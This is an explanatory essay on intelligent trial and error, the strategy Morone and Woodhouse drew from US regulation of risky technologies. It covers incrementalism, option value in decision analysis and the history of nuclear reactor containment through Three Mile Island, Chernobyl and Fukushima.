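# Intelligent trial and error as a strategy for averting technological catastrophe

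## Learning from mistakes when one mistake could be a catastrophe

Intelligent trial and error is an approach to governing dangerous technologies when nobody can predict all the ways they might fail. People who follow it expect to make mistakes and try to arrange things beforehand so that the mistakes are bearable, show up early and can still be corrected. The approach comes from political science. Joseph Morone, then at General Electric's research and development division, and Edward Woodhouse, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, developed it in the 1980s from the record of how the United States had regulated chemicals, nuclear reactors, genetic engineering and threats to the atmosphere.

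In *Averting Catastrophe*, first published in 1986, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe in the United States despite close calls. They set no exact threshold for a catastrophe, but they had in mind unintended physical harm on the scale of thousands of deaths a year. The worst American reactor accident to that date, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, ruined the plant owner's finances, but the average radiation dose to residents within fifty miles was less than 1 percent of what they receive each year from background radiation. A leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people in 1984, but the question concerned only the American record.

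Morone and Woodhouse considered four explanations for the absence of disaster. The country might have been lucky. The harm might still be on its way, as with cancers that take decades to appear. Officials might have improvised a response to each danger and carried nothing over to the next. Or the good record might be partly the product of a deliberate process for finding and reducing risks. They set out to explore this last possibility, although they began with the common belief that the government had botched the job. After studying the regulatory histories and interviewing about thirty people at agencies, interest groups and congressional offices, they concluded that all four explanations held some truth, and that regulators had behaved far more sensibly than the two researchers had expected. People can dispute how much an absence of disaster proves, but the strategies can be judged separately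 from that claim.

### Small steps, and why they seem unsuited to dangerous technology

Both men had worked at Yale for the political scientist Charles Lindblom, and they dedicated the book to him. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an administrator making policy on inflation. A full analysis would require the administrator to rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and work out how much of each was worth how much of every other. The administrator would then list all possible policies, from total central control to the removal of all public controls, compare them, and pick the one that yielded the most value.

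Lindblom held that officials can weigh every goal and compare every policy only on very simple problems, and that most officials facing complex ones make "successive limited comparisons" instead. An official concerned with inflation might aim to keep prices level, consider one or two other goals, ignore the rest, and compare a handful of policies. Lindblom called policymaking by small steps, limited analysis and repeated correction "disjointed incrementalism." The official does not need to be right at the outset, because he or she can use the results of each step to decide what to change in the next.

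Jonathan Bendor, reviewing the literature in *Incrementalism* (2015), found that the case against full analysis had grown stronger since 1959, as evidence accumulated about the limits of individual reasoning and the effects of conflicting preferences on policy. Disjointed incrementalism had almost disappeared as a complete strategy, although its separate rules of thumb were thriving in many applied fields. Morone and Woodhouse rely most on the case against full analysis. Their argument requires the premise that regulators of a complex technology cannot work everything out beforehand, but not Lindblom's remedy in its original form, which they thought plainly inadequate for some hazards.

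They gave four reasons for thinking so. First, an environmental "trial" may cover a continent or the whole planet and expose billions of people to the result. Second, some damage cannot be undone within any useful time, if at all. A contaminated aquifer may take centuries to recover, and an extinct species does not come back. Third, feedback showing that a policy or technology has gone wrong comes slowly. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. Harm builds up during the delay, and late corrections achieve less than early ones. Fourth, there are too many hazards to watch. American industry was using more than sixty thousand chemicals, and nobody had the information needed to identify the worst ones and deal with them first.

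Scale and irreversibility make an error hard to survive, while delay and sheer number make it hard to notice. Morone and Woodhouse later classified decision problems in a matrix by these two dimensions, severity and feedback. Neither difficulty is absolute. They had expected slow feedback to make trial and error nearly useless for chemicals, but found that there had been warnings about pesticides from the start. Beekeepers noticed dead bees soon after farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Entomologists confirmed the complaint by netting a tree together with its bees and spraying it as usual, and by the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling orchardists to wait until the trees had finished blossoming. Society could survive that error in an orchard, but waiting for the same kind of evidence about a reactor meltdown would mean waiting for one to happen.

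One response is to aim for no errors at all. The political scientist Todd LaPorte had pointed to air traffic control as a hazardous activity that comes close. Morone and Woodhouse regarded it as an exception, because controllers have nearly complete information and few things can go wrong. With new technologies, uncertainty is greatest at the beginning, when regulators would have to identify the errors they wanted to rule out. Morone and Woodhouse concluded that regulators will make mistakes, some of which could be catastrophic, and they devoted the rest of the book to that problem.

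### Five strategies and the loop that joins them

They looked for answers in five regulatory histories:

- Toxic chemicals: pesticides and industrial substances that companies had put into wide use before anyone knew much about their effects.
- Nuclear power: the danger that a reactor accident would release radiation over the surrounding population.
- Recombinant DNA research: the fear that bacteria carrying genes spliced in from another organism would escape from a laboratory and spread disease.
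- The ozone layer: the possibility that supersonic aircraft and fluorocarbons would thin the gas that screens out ultraviolet light.
- The greenhouse effect: the warming of the climate by carbon dioxide and other gases.

Morone and Woodhouse drew five strategies from these cases. The first is to protect against the worst outcome. Regulators try to prevent trouble, but they cannot foresee every form it might take, so they also try to limit the damage. They can ban the technology, restrict its use, or build in safeguards that stop an error from becoming an accident, contain an accident once it happens, or soften its effects on the public. An outright ban is usually impractical, and measures taken after the accident are rarely enough, so regulators mostly rely on some combination of restriction, prevention and containment.

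The second strategy, caution, determines how strong that protection should be. Regulators who follow it design for the worst case they can credibly describe, even if a milder one is more likely. They also place the burden of proof on the party that wants to proceed, which must show that the activity is safe. The record here was mixed, and Morone and Woodhouse thought regulators should have been more conservative about some risks.

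The next step is testing, in which experimenters provoke or simulate the hazard under controlled conditions so that fewer people learn about it by experiencing it. How much testing can achieve depends on the hazard. Biologists could run worst-case experiments with recombinant organisms in a secure laboratory, but nobody can run a realistic test on the atmosphere.

Regulators fill some of the gaps that tests leave by learning from experience. They watch for mishaps that occur despite the precautions and change the rules to prevent them from happening again. Morone and Woodhouse judged this the least developed of the five strategies. Regulators mostly waited for errors to turn up and then reacted. They would have done better to decide beforehand who would look for errors and how to make sure any discovery got immediate attention.

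The remaining strategy is to set priorities, because no agency can test or monitor everything. Officials pick the hazards or uncertainties that matter most and work on those first. They will miss some dangers this way, but Morone and Woodhouse consider that less bad than being overwhelmed by all of them.

Taken together, the five strategies make up what they called a catastrophe-aversion system. It runs as a loop of three steps:

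1. Put protection in place against the possible hazard, and err on the side of caution.
2. Reduce the uncertainty by testing and by monitoring experience, in both cases starting with what matters most.
3. Revise the original precautions in the light of the results. Tighten them if the danger looks worse than people first feared, and loosen them if it looks milder.

Intelligent trial and error puts protection before the trial, because only then can regulators safely learn from what goes wrong. This is easy to miss. *Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks*, a review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor in January 1987, also counted five strategies, but it listed trial and error and learning from experience separately and gave protection no entry of its own. Without protection, the other strategies amount to ordinary trial and error with better information, which is still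 open to the objection that some errors can't be survived.

The third step can relax rules as well as tighten them, so researchers and companies have less reason to fight a strict rule at the start. Something like this happened with recombinant DNA. The National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, at first prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for all others. It then withdrew the prohibitions and most of the containment rules as tests and laboratory experience proved reassuring. Nuclear regulation began from a similar position but grew tighter over the years. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the difference to the risks of gene splicing being easier to contain and test.

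That explanation limits how far the best example supports the whole scheme. None of the five histories showed the complete loop in operation. Recombinant DNA came closest, but Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged that it was also the easiest of the five problems. They still thought the system could be applied to virtually any risky technology. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the separate strategies, each of which they found in use somewhere. The loop also provides no rule for when to stop adding precautions. Regulators can apply every strategy more strictly at greater cost, and Morone and Woodhouse found them much worse at deciding how safe was safe enough than at preventing the worst outcomes.

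Analysis has a smaller role in this strategy than Lindblom's imaginary administrator would give it. Each recombinant DNA test narrowed a particular uncertainty, and officials then adjusted particular rules. The tests were not meant to prove that the research as a whole was safe or unsafe. Morone and Woodhouse called this using analysis in support of strategy, and they contrasted it with attempts to calculate the absolute safety of a reactor and base the decision on the result.

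The five histories also differ from Lindblom's account, in which policy can improve without anyone intending the process. In his account, competing groups pursue their own interests and object when a policy hurts them, and the resulting corrections add up. The officials in the five histories could not rely on that, because the first serious objection might have come only after a disaster. Some deliberately set up conditions in which they could make mistakes and learn from them, and they chose different protections for different hazards.

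### From "catastrophe-aversion system" to "intelligent trial and error"

The idea is older than its present name. In 1988 Woodhouse published a chapter on decisions about risk titled "Sophisticated trial and error". By 1993 the term had become "intelligent trial-and-error", which appeared in the title of a chapter that Woodhouse wrote with David Collingridge for a volume on Lindblom's work. They presented the concept as a supplement that would give disjointed incrementalism a sharper focus. They also thought the older theory had stalled, and Bendor's *Incrementalism* quotes them as writing that it "has not spawned a lively research tradition". Also in 1993, Woodhouse became Lindblom's co-author on the third edition of the textbook *The Policy-Making Process*.

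The emphasis changed along with the name. Morone and Woodhouse's next book, *The demise of nuclear energy* (1989), dealt with how American politics failed to change a multibillion-dollar reactor program as the public turned against it. They argued that different early safety decisions would have preserved public confidence. The commitment to the program became too large to revise, a problem that none of the five strategies of 1986 addresses directly. Collingridge had been approaching the same problem from another direction. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, credit his 1980 work with the observation that people can steer a technology easily only while they know too little about its harms, and that control has become slow and costly by the time they know enough.

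The shift was complete about three decades later in The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*, an essay that credits its underlying argument to Collingridge and Woodhouse. It reduces intelligent trial and error to two questions, whether people will learn about their mistakes before the mistakes become serious and whether they will still be able to choose differently when they do. It recommends slow development, small scale, a variety of competing designs and a real say for the public. Protection against the worst case is no longer a separate first step, and advance testing counts for less because the essay holds that reliable knowledge of a new technology comes only from experience with it.

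The later version fills a gap in the earlier one, which had little to offer once a bad design was entrenched, but it is a poor replacement for the earlier version. A developer could build slowly, on a small scale and with full public consent, and still have nothing in place to prevent a catastrophic accident. For a technology that could cause one, the five strategies of 1986 remain the core of the approach, and flexibility is best treated as an addition to them.

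## When trial and error works, and how to make it work

Ordinary trial and error works well when the effects of errors are mild enough to bear and intelligible feedback arrives fairly soon after a policy starts. Morone and Woodhouse treated both conditions as matters of degree. Together the conditions form a matrix, with errors ranging from mild to catastrophic and feedback ranging from prompt and clear to none at all.

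| | Errors are bearable | Errors are severe |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback is prompt and clear** | Ordinary budgeting | Running a nuclear reactor |
| **Feedback is late, unclear or missing** | Crime policy | Nuclear waste disposal; crisis decisions |

Ordinary budgeting and much economic policy belong in the top left. Officials watch a few important figures, such as the money supply, compare them with targets and adjust policy. Economists disagree about which adjustment to make, but they can see the results fairly soon. Missing a target is usually tolerable, though a deep recession may not be. Morone and Woodhouse admitted that they could not say exactly where ordinary trial and error stops being appropriate.

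In crime policy, the difficulty is instead working out what caused a result. Suppose a police department puts more officers in the subways and crime falls. The officers may have caused the fall, but so may the economy, another social program or even the weather. If crime rises, the extra officers may still have helped, but something else outweighed their effect. A department that wrongly credits the extra officers for a fall in crime may recommend the tactic to other cities, where it fails.

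All the technologies that Morone and Woodhouse studied could cause a catastrophe, so none belongs in the left-hand column. Reactors fit best at the top right, because operators would soon know about a meltdown, though too late to protect the people nearby. Some errors with nuclear waste might stay hidden for hundreds or thousands of years. In a crisis, officials have little information, little time and almost no room for error.

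### Four ways to repair the conditions

For problems outside the top left cell, Morone and Woodhouse recommended changing the situation so that trial and error can work. They proposed a different change for each kind of difficulty.

If errors would be severe, regulators should put protection in place before the trial begins. This is the first step of the catastrophe-aversion system, and the fix for trial and error that Morone and Woodhouse focused on most.

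If feedback is slow, decision makers can try several options at once. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program of the Second World War. A uranium bomb needed a lot of uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, and nobody knew which method of separating it would work. Officials feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so they had no time to try the methods one after another. According to the US Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*, a review in May 1942 found no front runner. James Conant, one of the program's scientific leaders, warned that discarding a method at that stage might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously." The reviewers recommended pushing ahead with three separation methods and with the reactor that would make plutonium, the other possible bomb material.

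The leaders did drop some options. They cancelled the centrifuge in November 1942 and, according to the online history *The Manhattan Project*, sent the two remaining separation methods straight to full-scale plants without a pilot stage. Lenfle (2011) reported in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that by the spring of 1944 neither method was enriching uranium well enough. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested adding thermal diffusion, which the leaders had passed over earlier, to enrich the uranium slightly before it went to the other plants. By April 1945 the managers had confirmed that running the uranium through all three processes in sequence worked best. The methods succeeded in combination, whereas economists had usually described parallel trials as a race that one method wins.

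A backup design also saved the plutonium bomb. Measurements in 1944 showed that plutonium would go off too early in the design that Los Alamos had favored. A small group there had been working on the backup, and Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around it.

Saving time this way was expensive, and the government eventually spent more than $2 billion, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The economist Richard Nelson, whose 1959 analysis Lenfle discusses, thought parallel development was best suited to cases where people know too little to choose one option with confidence and have too little time to try them one by one. Research at the RAND Corporation, where Nelson worked, found that the benefit of adding another option falls quickly after the first three or four.

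Parallel trials also solve only part of the problem of delay. They help people find out which option works, provided that each option's merits become clear within a few years, but they do not make hidden harm appear any sooner. If companies released four new pesticides together, any chronic effect of each might still take decades to appear, and in the meantime the public would be exposed to all four. Parallel trials cannot fix the delay for nuclear waste, which Morone and Woodhouse gave as the extreme example of delayed feedback.

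When the causes of a problem are hard to separate, officials can run pilot programs in selected places and control as many other influences as possible. Morone and Woodhouse thought the only other sensible response was to set a more modest goal, as some criminal justice professionals had done when they gave up on rehabilitating offenders and settled for keeping them off the streets for a while. They acknowledged that political obstacles had hampered many pilots. Even a completed pilot can be inconclusive, as happened with the American experiments of the 1970s that gave families a guaranteed minimum income.

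Crisis decisions allow no time for feedback and no room for error, so the people who will make them have to practice beforehand. Airline pilots and air traffic controllers learn to handle emergencies through simulation, and in the 1980s the nuclear industry was beginning to train reactor operators the same way. Morone and Woodhouse doubted that a president would sit through simulated crises, but they thought the president's immediate subordinates should, to find weak links, delaying tactics and fallback positions. Trainees can make mistakes safely in a simulator, but they can practice only for emergencies that somebody has thought of.

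### What a long delay costs

A delay between use and harm does the most damage while use of a technology is growing. Suppose that yearly use of a chemical doubles every *d* years, and that harm appears *L* years after the use that caused it. By the time anyone sees the first harm, yearly use has grown by a factor of 2^(L/d).

Suppose a chemical's harm appears 25 years after use, about as long as persuasive evidence against DDT took to accumulate, and its use doubles every 5 years, a figure invented for this example. By the time the first harm shows, use will have grown to 32 times its original level. Because that harm comes only from the earliest use, yearly harm would keep rising for another 25 years even if everyone stopped using the chemical that day. If harm is proportional to use, it would reach 32 times its initial level.

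The table shows what happens if regulators halve the lag, the growth rate or both. The last column gives total use before the first harm appears, in years of use at the starting rate.

| Lag before harm shows | Doubling time | Growth in yearly use by then | Total use by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 5 years | 32 times | 224 |
| 12.5 years | 5 years | 5.7 times | 34 |
| 25 years | 10 years | 5.7 times | 67 |
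| 12.5 years | 10 years | 2.4 times | 20 |

Halving either the lag or the growth rate reduces the growth in yearly use from a factor of 32 to 5.7, because that growth depends only on the ratio of *L* to *d*. Halving the lag reduces total use more, and with it the harm already on its way, because slower growth still leaves 25 years of exposure.

Regulators can't change how long a cancer takes to develop, but they can get evidence sooner by testing a chemical on animals or monitoring the health of the workers most exposed to it. They can also slow the growth in its use by restricting early uses. However, a rare harm is harder to notice among fewer users, so a restriction may delay the evidence unless somebody is looking for harm. The arithmetic leaves out this effect.

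### Calculating the answer or correcting the policy

When trial and error looks too dangerous, a decision maker may try to work out the right choice beforehand, as Lindblom's imaginary administrator did. Morone and Woodhouse called this the analytic approach. For each option, the decision maker multiplies the value of every possible consequence by its probability and adds up the results to get the option's expected value, then picks the option with the highest expected value.

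Morone and Woodhouse shared Lindblom's doubts about full analysis and extended them to crises. Careful calculation seems most necessary in a crisis, but goals are often ambiguous then and information about consequences is "little more than guesswork." They leaned toward what they called the strategic approach, a family of theories built on trial and error that includes disjointed incrementalism and Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human reasoning.

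They still wanted a great deal of analysis, provided it served the strategy, as the recombinant DNA tests had. For example, they valued probabilistic risk assessment as a way to find the weak points in a reactor.

Morone and Woodhouse used climate research in the early 1980s as their example of analysis without a strategy. A 1983 National Research Council report made more than a hundred research recommendations, on subjects from cloudiness to agricultural pests. They agreed that all the answers would be interesting, but complained that nobody had worked out which ones would matter most in deciding whether to act, or which warning signs should prompt action.

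### The decision analyst's reply

A decision analyst could accept that complaint and reply that it is itself a point from decision analysis. Analysts value information by how much better a person could expect to do by learning it before choosing. If no possible finding would change the choice, the information is worth nothing to that decision. An analyst would have wanted to shorten the list of climate studies for the same reason that Morone and Woodhouse did.

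The analyst can also deny that maximizing expected value means deciding everything at the start. Two economic studies dealt with irreversible actions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined activities with uncertain environmental costs, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Their central idea is that delaying an irreversible step leaves people free to use what they learn in the meantime, and that this freedom has a value of its own.

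In an example with invented numbers, the owner of a wetland can drain it now or decide in ten years. Draining it now earns 10 over the first decade. After that, the drained land has a 60 percent chance of being worth 50 and a 40 percent chance of causing a loss of 50. Draining is irreversible, but before the second decade begins, research will show which outcome to expect.

- **Drain now:** 10 + (0.6 × 50) − (0.4 × 50) = 20.
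- **Wait, but judge the future by its average:** 0 + (0.6 × 50) − (0.4 × 50) = 10.
- **Wait, and drain only if the news is good:** 0 + (0.6 × 50) = 30.

The owner should wait, because waiting is worth 30 and draining now is worth 20. An analyst who replaces the uncertain future with its average would value waiting at only 10 and recommend draining now. This mistakenly assumes that the owner would drain the wetland even after learning that it would bring a loss. Arrow and Fisher called the difference between the two values of waiting, 30 − 10 = 20, quasi-option value, though many economists now just say option value.

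Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, wrote that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, had used averages in this way. Fisher also proved that the environmental idea is equivalent to a result in the theory of business investment, in which a firm gains by postponing a factory until it knows more about future prices.

Option value makes waiting more attractive, but not always the better choice. If draining the wetland earned 25 in the first decade, draining now would be worth 35, more than the 30 from waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stressed that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that waiting is always right. The result also doesn't automatically extend to choices about how much to develop. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argued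 that it holds widely for such choices and that the real exceptions are unusual, although some economists had concluded that it often fails.

Where the information comes from matters more in practice. In the wetland example, researchers can find the answer while the land stays untouched. Sometimes people can learn only by going ahead, and Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this strengthens the case for some development. They gave the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. How much development this justifies then depends on how much is needed to get the information. If a few wells would be enough, the company doesn't need to build the whole field first.

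At this point the two approaches lead to much the same advice. Under either one, decision makers favor outside research when it can answer the question and a small trial when only experience can. They also treat the first decision as one of a series, and give up some immediate benefit to keep later choices open.

They still differ over how far to trust the numbers. The wetland calculation works because the owner knows both possible outcomes and their odds, and will get the answer in time. With a new technology, the most important outcome may be one nobody has listed. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, concedes that people know very little about the odds of catastrophic climate change, but argues that the framework still applies if waiting would reveal them. Including option value lets expected-value analysis account for learning,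 but it can't supply the missing probabilities. Protection is more useful against dangers nobody has listed, since a strong containment building can hold back the effects of some accidents its designers never imagined.

The calculation also depends on what happens during the wait. The wetland's owner can delay a decision without losing the wetland, but greenhouse gases accumulate while governments wait, and the OECD points out that the resulting warming can be as irreversible as money spent on preventing it. Similarly, if the use of a chemical already on the market is doubling every five years, postponing a decision allows the irreversible step to continue, and option value may then favor restricting the chemical before the evidence is complete.

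## Guarding against the worst case in nuclear reactors

A reactor accident starts with an error, such as a badly made pipe or an operator's mistake. It becomes a catastrophe only if a large amount of radioactive material reaches people. Each of the five kinds of protection in Morone and Woodhouse's first strategy interrupts this sequence at a different point.

| Point of intervention | Reactor example |
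|---|---|
| Prohibit the activity | License no reactors at all |
| Limit it | Cap the size or number of reactors, or restrict where companies may build them |
| Prevent errors from causing an accident | Backup pumps that flood an overheating core |
| Contain the accident | A gas-tight building around the reactor |
| Mitigate the harm | Remote sites, evacuation plans, pills that protect the thyroid |

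The United States wanted nuclear power, so its regulators did not rely on prohibition. They used the other four strategies in proportions that changed over time, and the largest change was a shift from containment to prevention.

Containment is the easier of the two to check. Engineers need to know the highest pressure and temperature an accident could produce inside the building, and whether the walls can withstand them. They do not need to know what caused the accident. They can also pump air into the finished building and measure how much leaks out.

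To check a reactor's preventive measures, engineers have to list every way an accident could start and show that something will stop each one. The list grows quickly because failures can combine. A system of 100 parts has 100 possible single failures, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Most combinations are harmless, but engineers still have to identify the dangerous ones, and nobody can prove that the list is complete.

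This advantage lasts only as long as engineers can put an upper limit on what the walls must withstand. Until 1966, American regulators thought they could.

### From remote sites to containment

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency then in charge of American reactors, set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee of outside scientists under the physicist Edward Teller. The committee continued the wartime practice of keeping reactors away from people. As the NRC's *Reactor Safety Course (R-800)* recounts, it assumed that the fuel would melt, the cooling system would burst and radioactive material would escape from an ordinary building. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975.) A rule of thumb then gave the distance within which nobody could live:

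R = 0.01 × √P

Here R is the distance in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A 50-megawatt test reactor needed a radius of 2.2 miles. A 3,000-megawatt reactor, typical of modern power plants, would need a radius of 17.3 miles, or about 940 square miles of empty land.

The committee soon applied its policy to a large test reactor that the AEC planned to build at Argonne National Laboratory, just outside Chicago. It told the AEC to shrink the reactor or move it. The laboratory's director supported moving it, and in 1949 the AEC approved a desert site in Idaho, about forty miles from the nearest city.

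General Electric's Knolls laboratory, near Schenectady, New York, wanted to keep its own reactor close to its staff. The committee was uneasy about the site, but it also feared that a move to Idaho would end the laboratory's reactor research. The Knolls scientists offered to enclose the whole reactor in a gas-tight steel sphere. They designed the sphere to withstand an explosion in the core and the reactions that would follow when the sodium coolant met water and air. The AEC accepted the idea but did not treat the sphere as a full substitute for distance, and the reactor still went to a thinly populated site.

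Submarine designers could use neither method. A crew at sea cannot evacuate, and ports are usually in cities. A submarine also has no room for a steel sphere, although the NRC points out that the hull provided some containment. The Navy therefore concentrated on preventing accidents. Its engineers built parts to withstand much higher temperatures and pressures than they expected, and gave every safety function a backup.

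By the late 1950s the AEC required both prevention and containment for power reactors on land. In 1958 it rejected a proposal for a small reactor without containment near Piqua, Ohio, and every commercial power reactor that it or the NRC later approved has had a containment structure of some kind. Engineers call this combination defense in depth. They assume that each layer of protection may fail, so they put another behind it. Ceramic fuel pellets hold most of the radioactive material, metal tubes surround the pellets, and a thick steel vessel and its pipes enclose the tubes. The containment building comes next, followed by an empty zone around it, evacuation plans and distance from the nearest town.

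Regulators still had to decide how severe an accident the containment building must withstand. In a 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, Brookhaven National Laboratory considered a 500-megawatt reactor that melted and released half its radioactive material into the air. On very pessimistic assumptions, the study estimated 3,400 early deaths and 43,000 injuries. Planning for that outcome would have pushed reactors hundreds of miles from any city. If regulators had instead assumed that safety equipment would stop every accident, they could have approved any site.

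The AEC settled on designing for the "maximum credible accident," the worst one its experts considered believable, which was usually a sudden break in a main cooling pipe. They left out a burst reactor vessel because manufacturers built and inspected the vessels to strict standards. Under the siting rule of 1962, applicants assumed that the core had melted and released all its noble gases and half its iodine into the building. They then had to show that a person at the edge of the uninhabited zone around the reactor would receive no more than 25 rem in two hours, about a twelfth of the dose at which radiation starts to kill.

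The rule made strict assumptions about how much material would escape from the fuel but optimistic ones about what the molten fuel would do next. Applicants could assume that the building would stay intact even after the core melted. Until 1966, regulators treated the core and the building as independent layers of protection.

### How larger reactors ended the guarantee

The largest American power reactor operating in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts of electricity. In 1963 utilities ordered three reactors two to three times as powerful as any then running. In 1966 they ordered twenty-one that were six times as powerful.

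Size matters because the radioactive material in a reactor's fuel keeps decaying and producing heat after the chain reaction stops. A couple of hours after shutdown, it still gives off about 1 percent of the reactor's full heat output. For a large reactor of the late 1960s, that was about 30 megawatts, which operators had no way to turn off. Brookhaven's scientists reexamined their 1957 study in 1965, this time with a 3,200-megawatt reactor. They calculated that without cooling, the core would melt through the steel vessel within hours. It might then melt through the concrete floor and up to 100 feet into the ground, an accident that people began to call the "China syndrome."

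Soil would have filtered the escaping material, so this path probably would not have killed anyone outside the plant's boundary. The finding mattered because it showed that a melted core could itself break the containment, which linked two layers of protection that regulators had treated as separate. Engineers later identified worse ways for this to happen, with the breach above ground. The AEC never published the reexamination, partly because of public relations concerns, and opponents of nuclear power later cited it as evidence of a cover-up.

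In the summer of 1966 the safeguards committee, by then called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, asked the two main manufacturers whether they could make containment survive a meltdown. General Electric said this was not feasible for its design. Westinghouse suggested a "core catcher," a cooled steel structure under the reactor vessel. It would help if the core melted downward, but not if gas built up until the containment walls gave way. No one knew enough about molten cores to guarantee that any device would work.

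So in 1967 the AEC turned to prevention. Earlier emergency cooling systems could handle only fairly small leaks. Those in new plants had to handle a complete break in the largest pipe, using tanks that emptied into the reactor when the pressure fell and pumps with their own backups. The NRC notes that a November 1965 draft of the official design criteria would have required containment to withstand a full meltdown, and that the July 1967 draft dropped this requirement.

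Regulators now had to think about causes. To judge the emergency cooling, they needed to know how hot the core would get after a pipe broke, and how far a burst of steam would hold back the incoming water. They could not measure some of this without melting a reactor. Each answer led to another question, such as whether the control rods and the pumps could fail together, whether the turbine could break up and throw metal through the safety equipment, or whether several systems thought to be independent shared a weakness.

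Regulators could not dismiss an unlikely sequence of events, because the whole defense depended on anticipating it. By 1978 they had issued more than a hundred guides on acceptable designs. A 1974 AEC study estimated that reactors due in the early 1970s took about 3.5 hours of labor per kilowatt to build, and that those due in the early 1980s would take 8.5. Morone and Woodhouse attributed part of the increase to design changes meant to make accidents less likely. The industry complained that reactors were already safer than large dams and chemical plants, which regulators couldn't disprove. But it had no proof that every possible cause of an accident had been identified.

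### Three Mile Island

The accident of March 28, 1979 followed a sequence that nobody had anticipated.

1. The main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Morone and Woodhouse wrote that maintenance workers had shut off the water by mistake, while the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* attributes the stoppage to a mechanical or electrical failure. The turbine and reactor then shut down automatically, as they should have.
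2. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water for the first eight minutes.
3. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. Cooling water began to escape through it.
4. An indicator in the control room led operators to believe that the valve had closed. They also had no instrument that measured the water level above the core.
5. Emergency cooling came on automatically. The operators thought the system was too full of water and cut the flow back.
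6. Steam collected in the pipes and made the main coolant pumps shake, so the operators turned those off too.

More than two hours passed before anyone realized the valve was open. An earlier version of the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that about half the core melted. Even so, the containment building trapped most of the radioactive material that escaped from the fuel. A person at the plant's boundary would have received less than 100 millirem, roughly what area residents get from natural sources in a year. A presidential commission concluded that even if the core had melted through the vessel, the building and the rock beneath it would probably have held most of the material.

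The accident was evidence against the belief that regulators had identified every path to a meltdown. They had concentrated on large, improbable breaks and assumed that a plant able to handle those could handle anything smaller. A stuck valve and a misleading indicator showed that this assumption was wrong, and a similar failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had given a warning eighteen months earlier. The containment building, which regulators had stopped relying on in 1967, held. That is good evidence for keeping a containment building even when nobody can guarantee that it will hold, but weaker evidence that such buildings would survive meltdowns in general, because the molten fuel in this accident never got out of the steel vessel.

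The reforms that followed mostly improved prevention. The NRC changed operator training and control-room design, and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. It also required emergency plans and regular drills. Proposals to strengthen containment met more resistance. Writers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists urged regulators to pay more attention to containment as the last barrier, and several reviews suggested core catchers or filtered vents to release pressure. None of these devices could guarantee containment in a large reactor, so regulators still had to decide how much protection was enough. The NRC later tried to do this by setting a numerical safety goal.

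### Chernobyl and Fukushima

*Averting Catastrophe* was published in the year of the accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and did not cover it. On April 26, 1986, the plant's operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. They had disabled safety systems and let the reactor become unstable. In that design, the chain reaction sped up as the cooling water boiled, and the control rods briefly sped it up further as they entered the core. The power surged within seconds, explosions tore open the reactor and its building, and the core burned for days. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* describes the accident as a fire "without provision for containment."

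On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant, on the Japanese coast, from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down and the diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami more than 40 feet high flooded most of the generators and the electrical equipment that distributed their power. The owner had prepared for a wave of about 20 feet. Three reactors lost cooling and their cores melted.

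The United Nations committee on the effects of radiation estimated the releases from these two accidents. A petabecquerel is a quadrillion radioactive decays per second.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors with melted or destroyed cores | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Containment | Held | None of the Western kind | Leaked |
| Iodine-131 released (petabecquerels) | Less than 0.001 | About 1,760 | 100 to 500 |
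| Cesium-137 released (petabecquerels) | Almost none | About 85 | 6 to 20 |

Acute radiation sickness killed 28 Chernobyl workers and firefighters within months. By 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children or teenagers, many of them caused by contaminated milk, and 15 of those patients had died. A group of United Nations agencies projected that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die of cancer. A United Nations committee has found no illness among Fukushima residents that it could attribute to radiation, although the Japanese government has accepted that one worker's fatal lung cancer resulted from the accident.

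Chernobyl is a strong argument for containment, but it doesn't prove that a Western containment building would have withstood the explosion. The US Environmental Protection Agency, in *Nuclear Incidents*, judged that such a building would have greatly reduced the accident's severity. But American containment buildings were not designed to withstand a reactor vessel bursting, let alone an explosion like Chernobyl's.

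Fukushima is better evidence that a damaged containment can still limit a release. The structures leaked, and escaping hydrogen exploded in the surrounding buildings. Even so, only about 1 to 3 percent of the cesium-137 in the three cores reached the air, compared with roughly 30 percent at Chernobyl.

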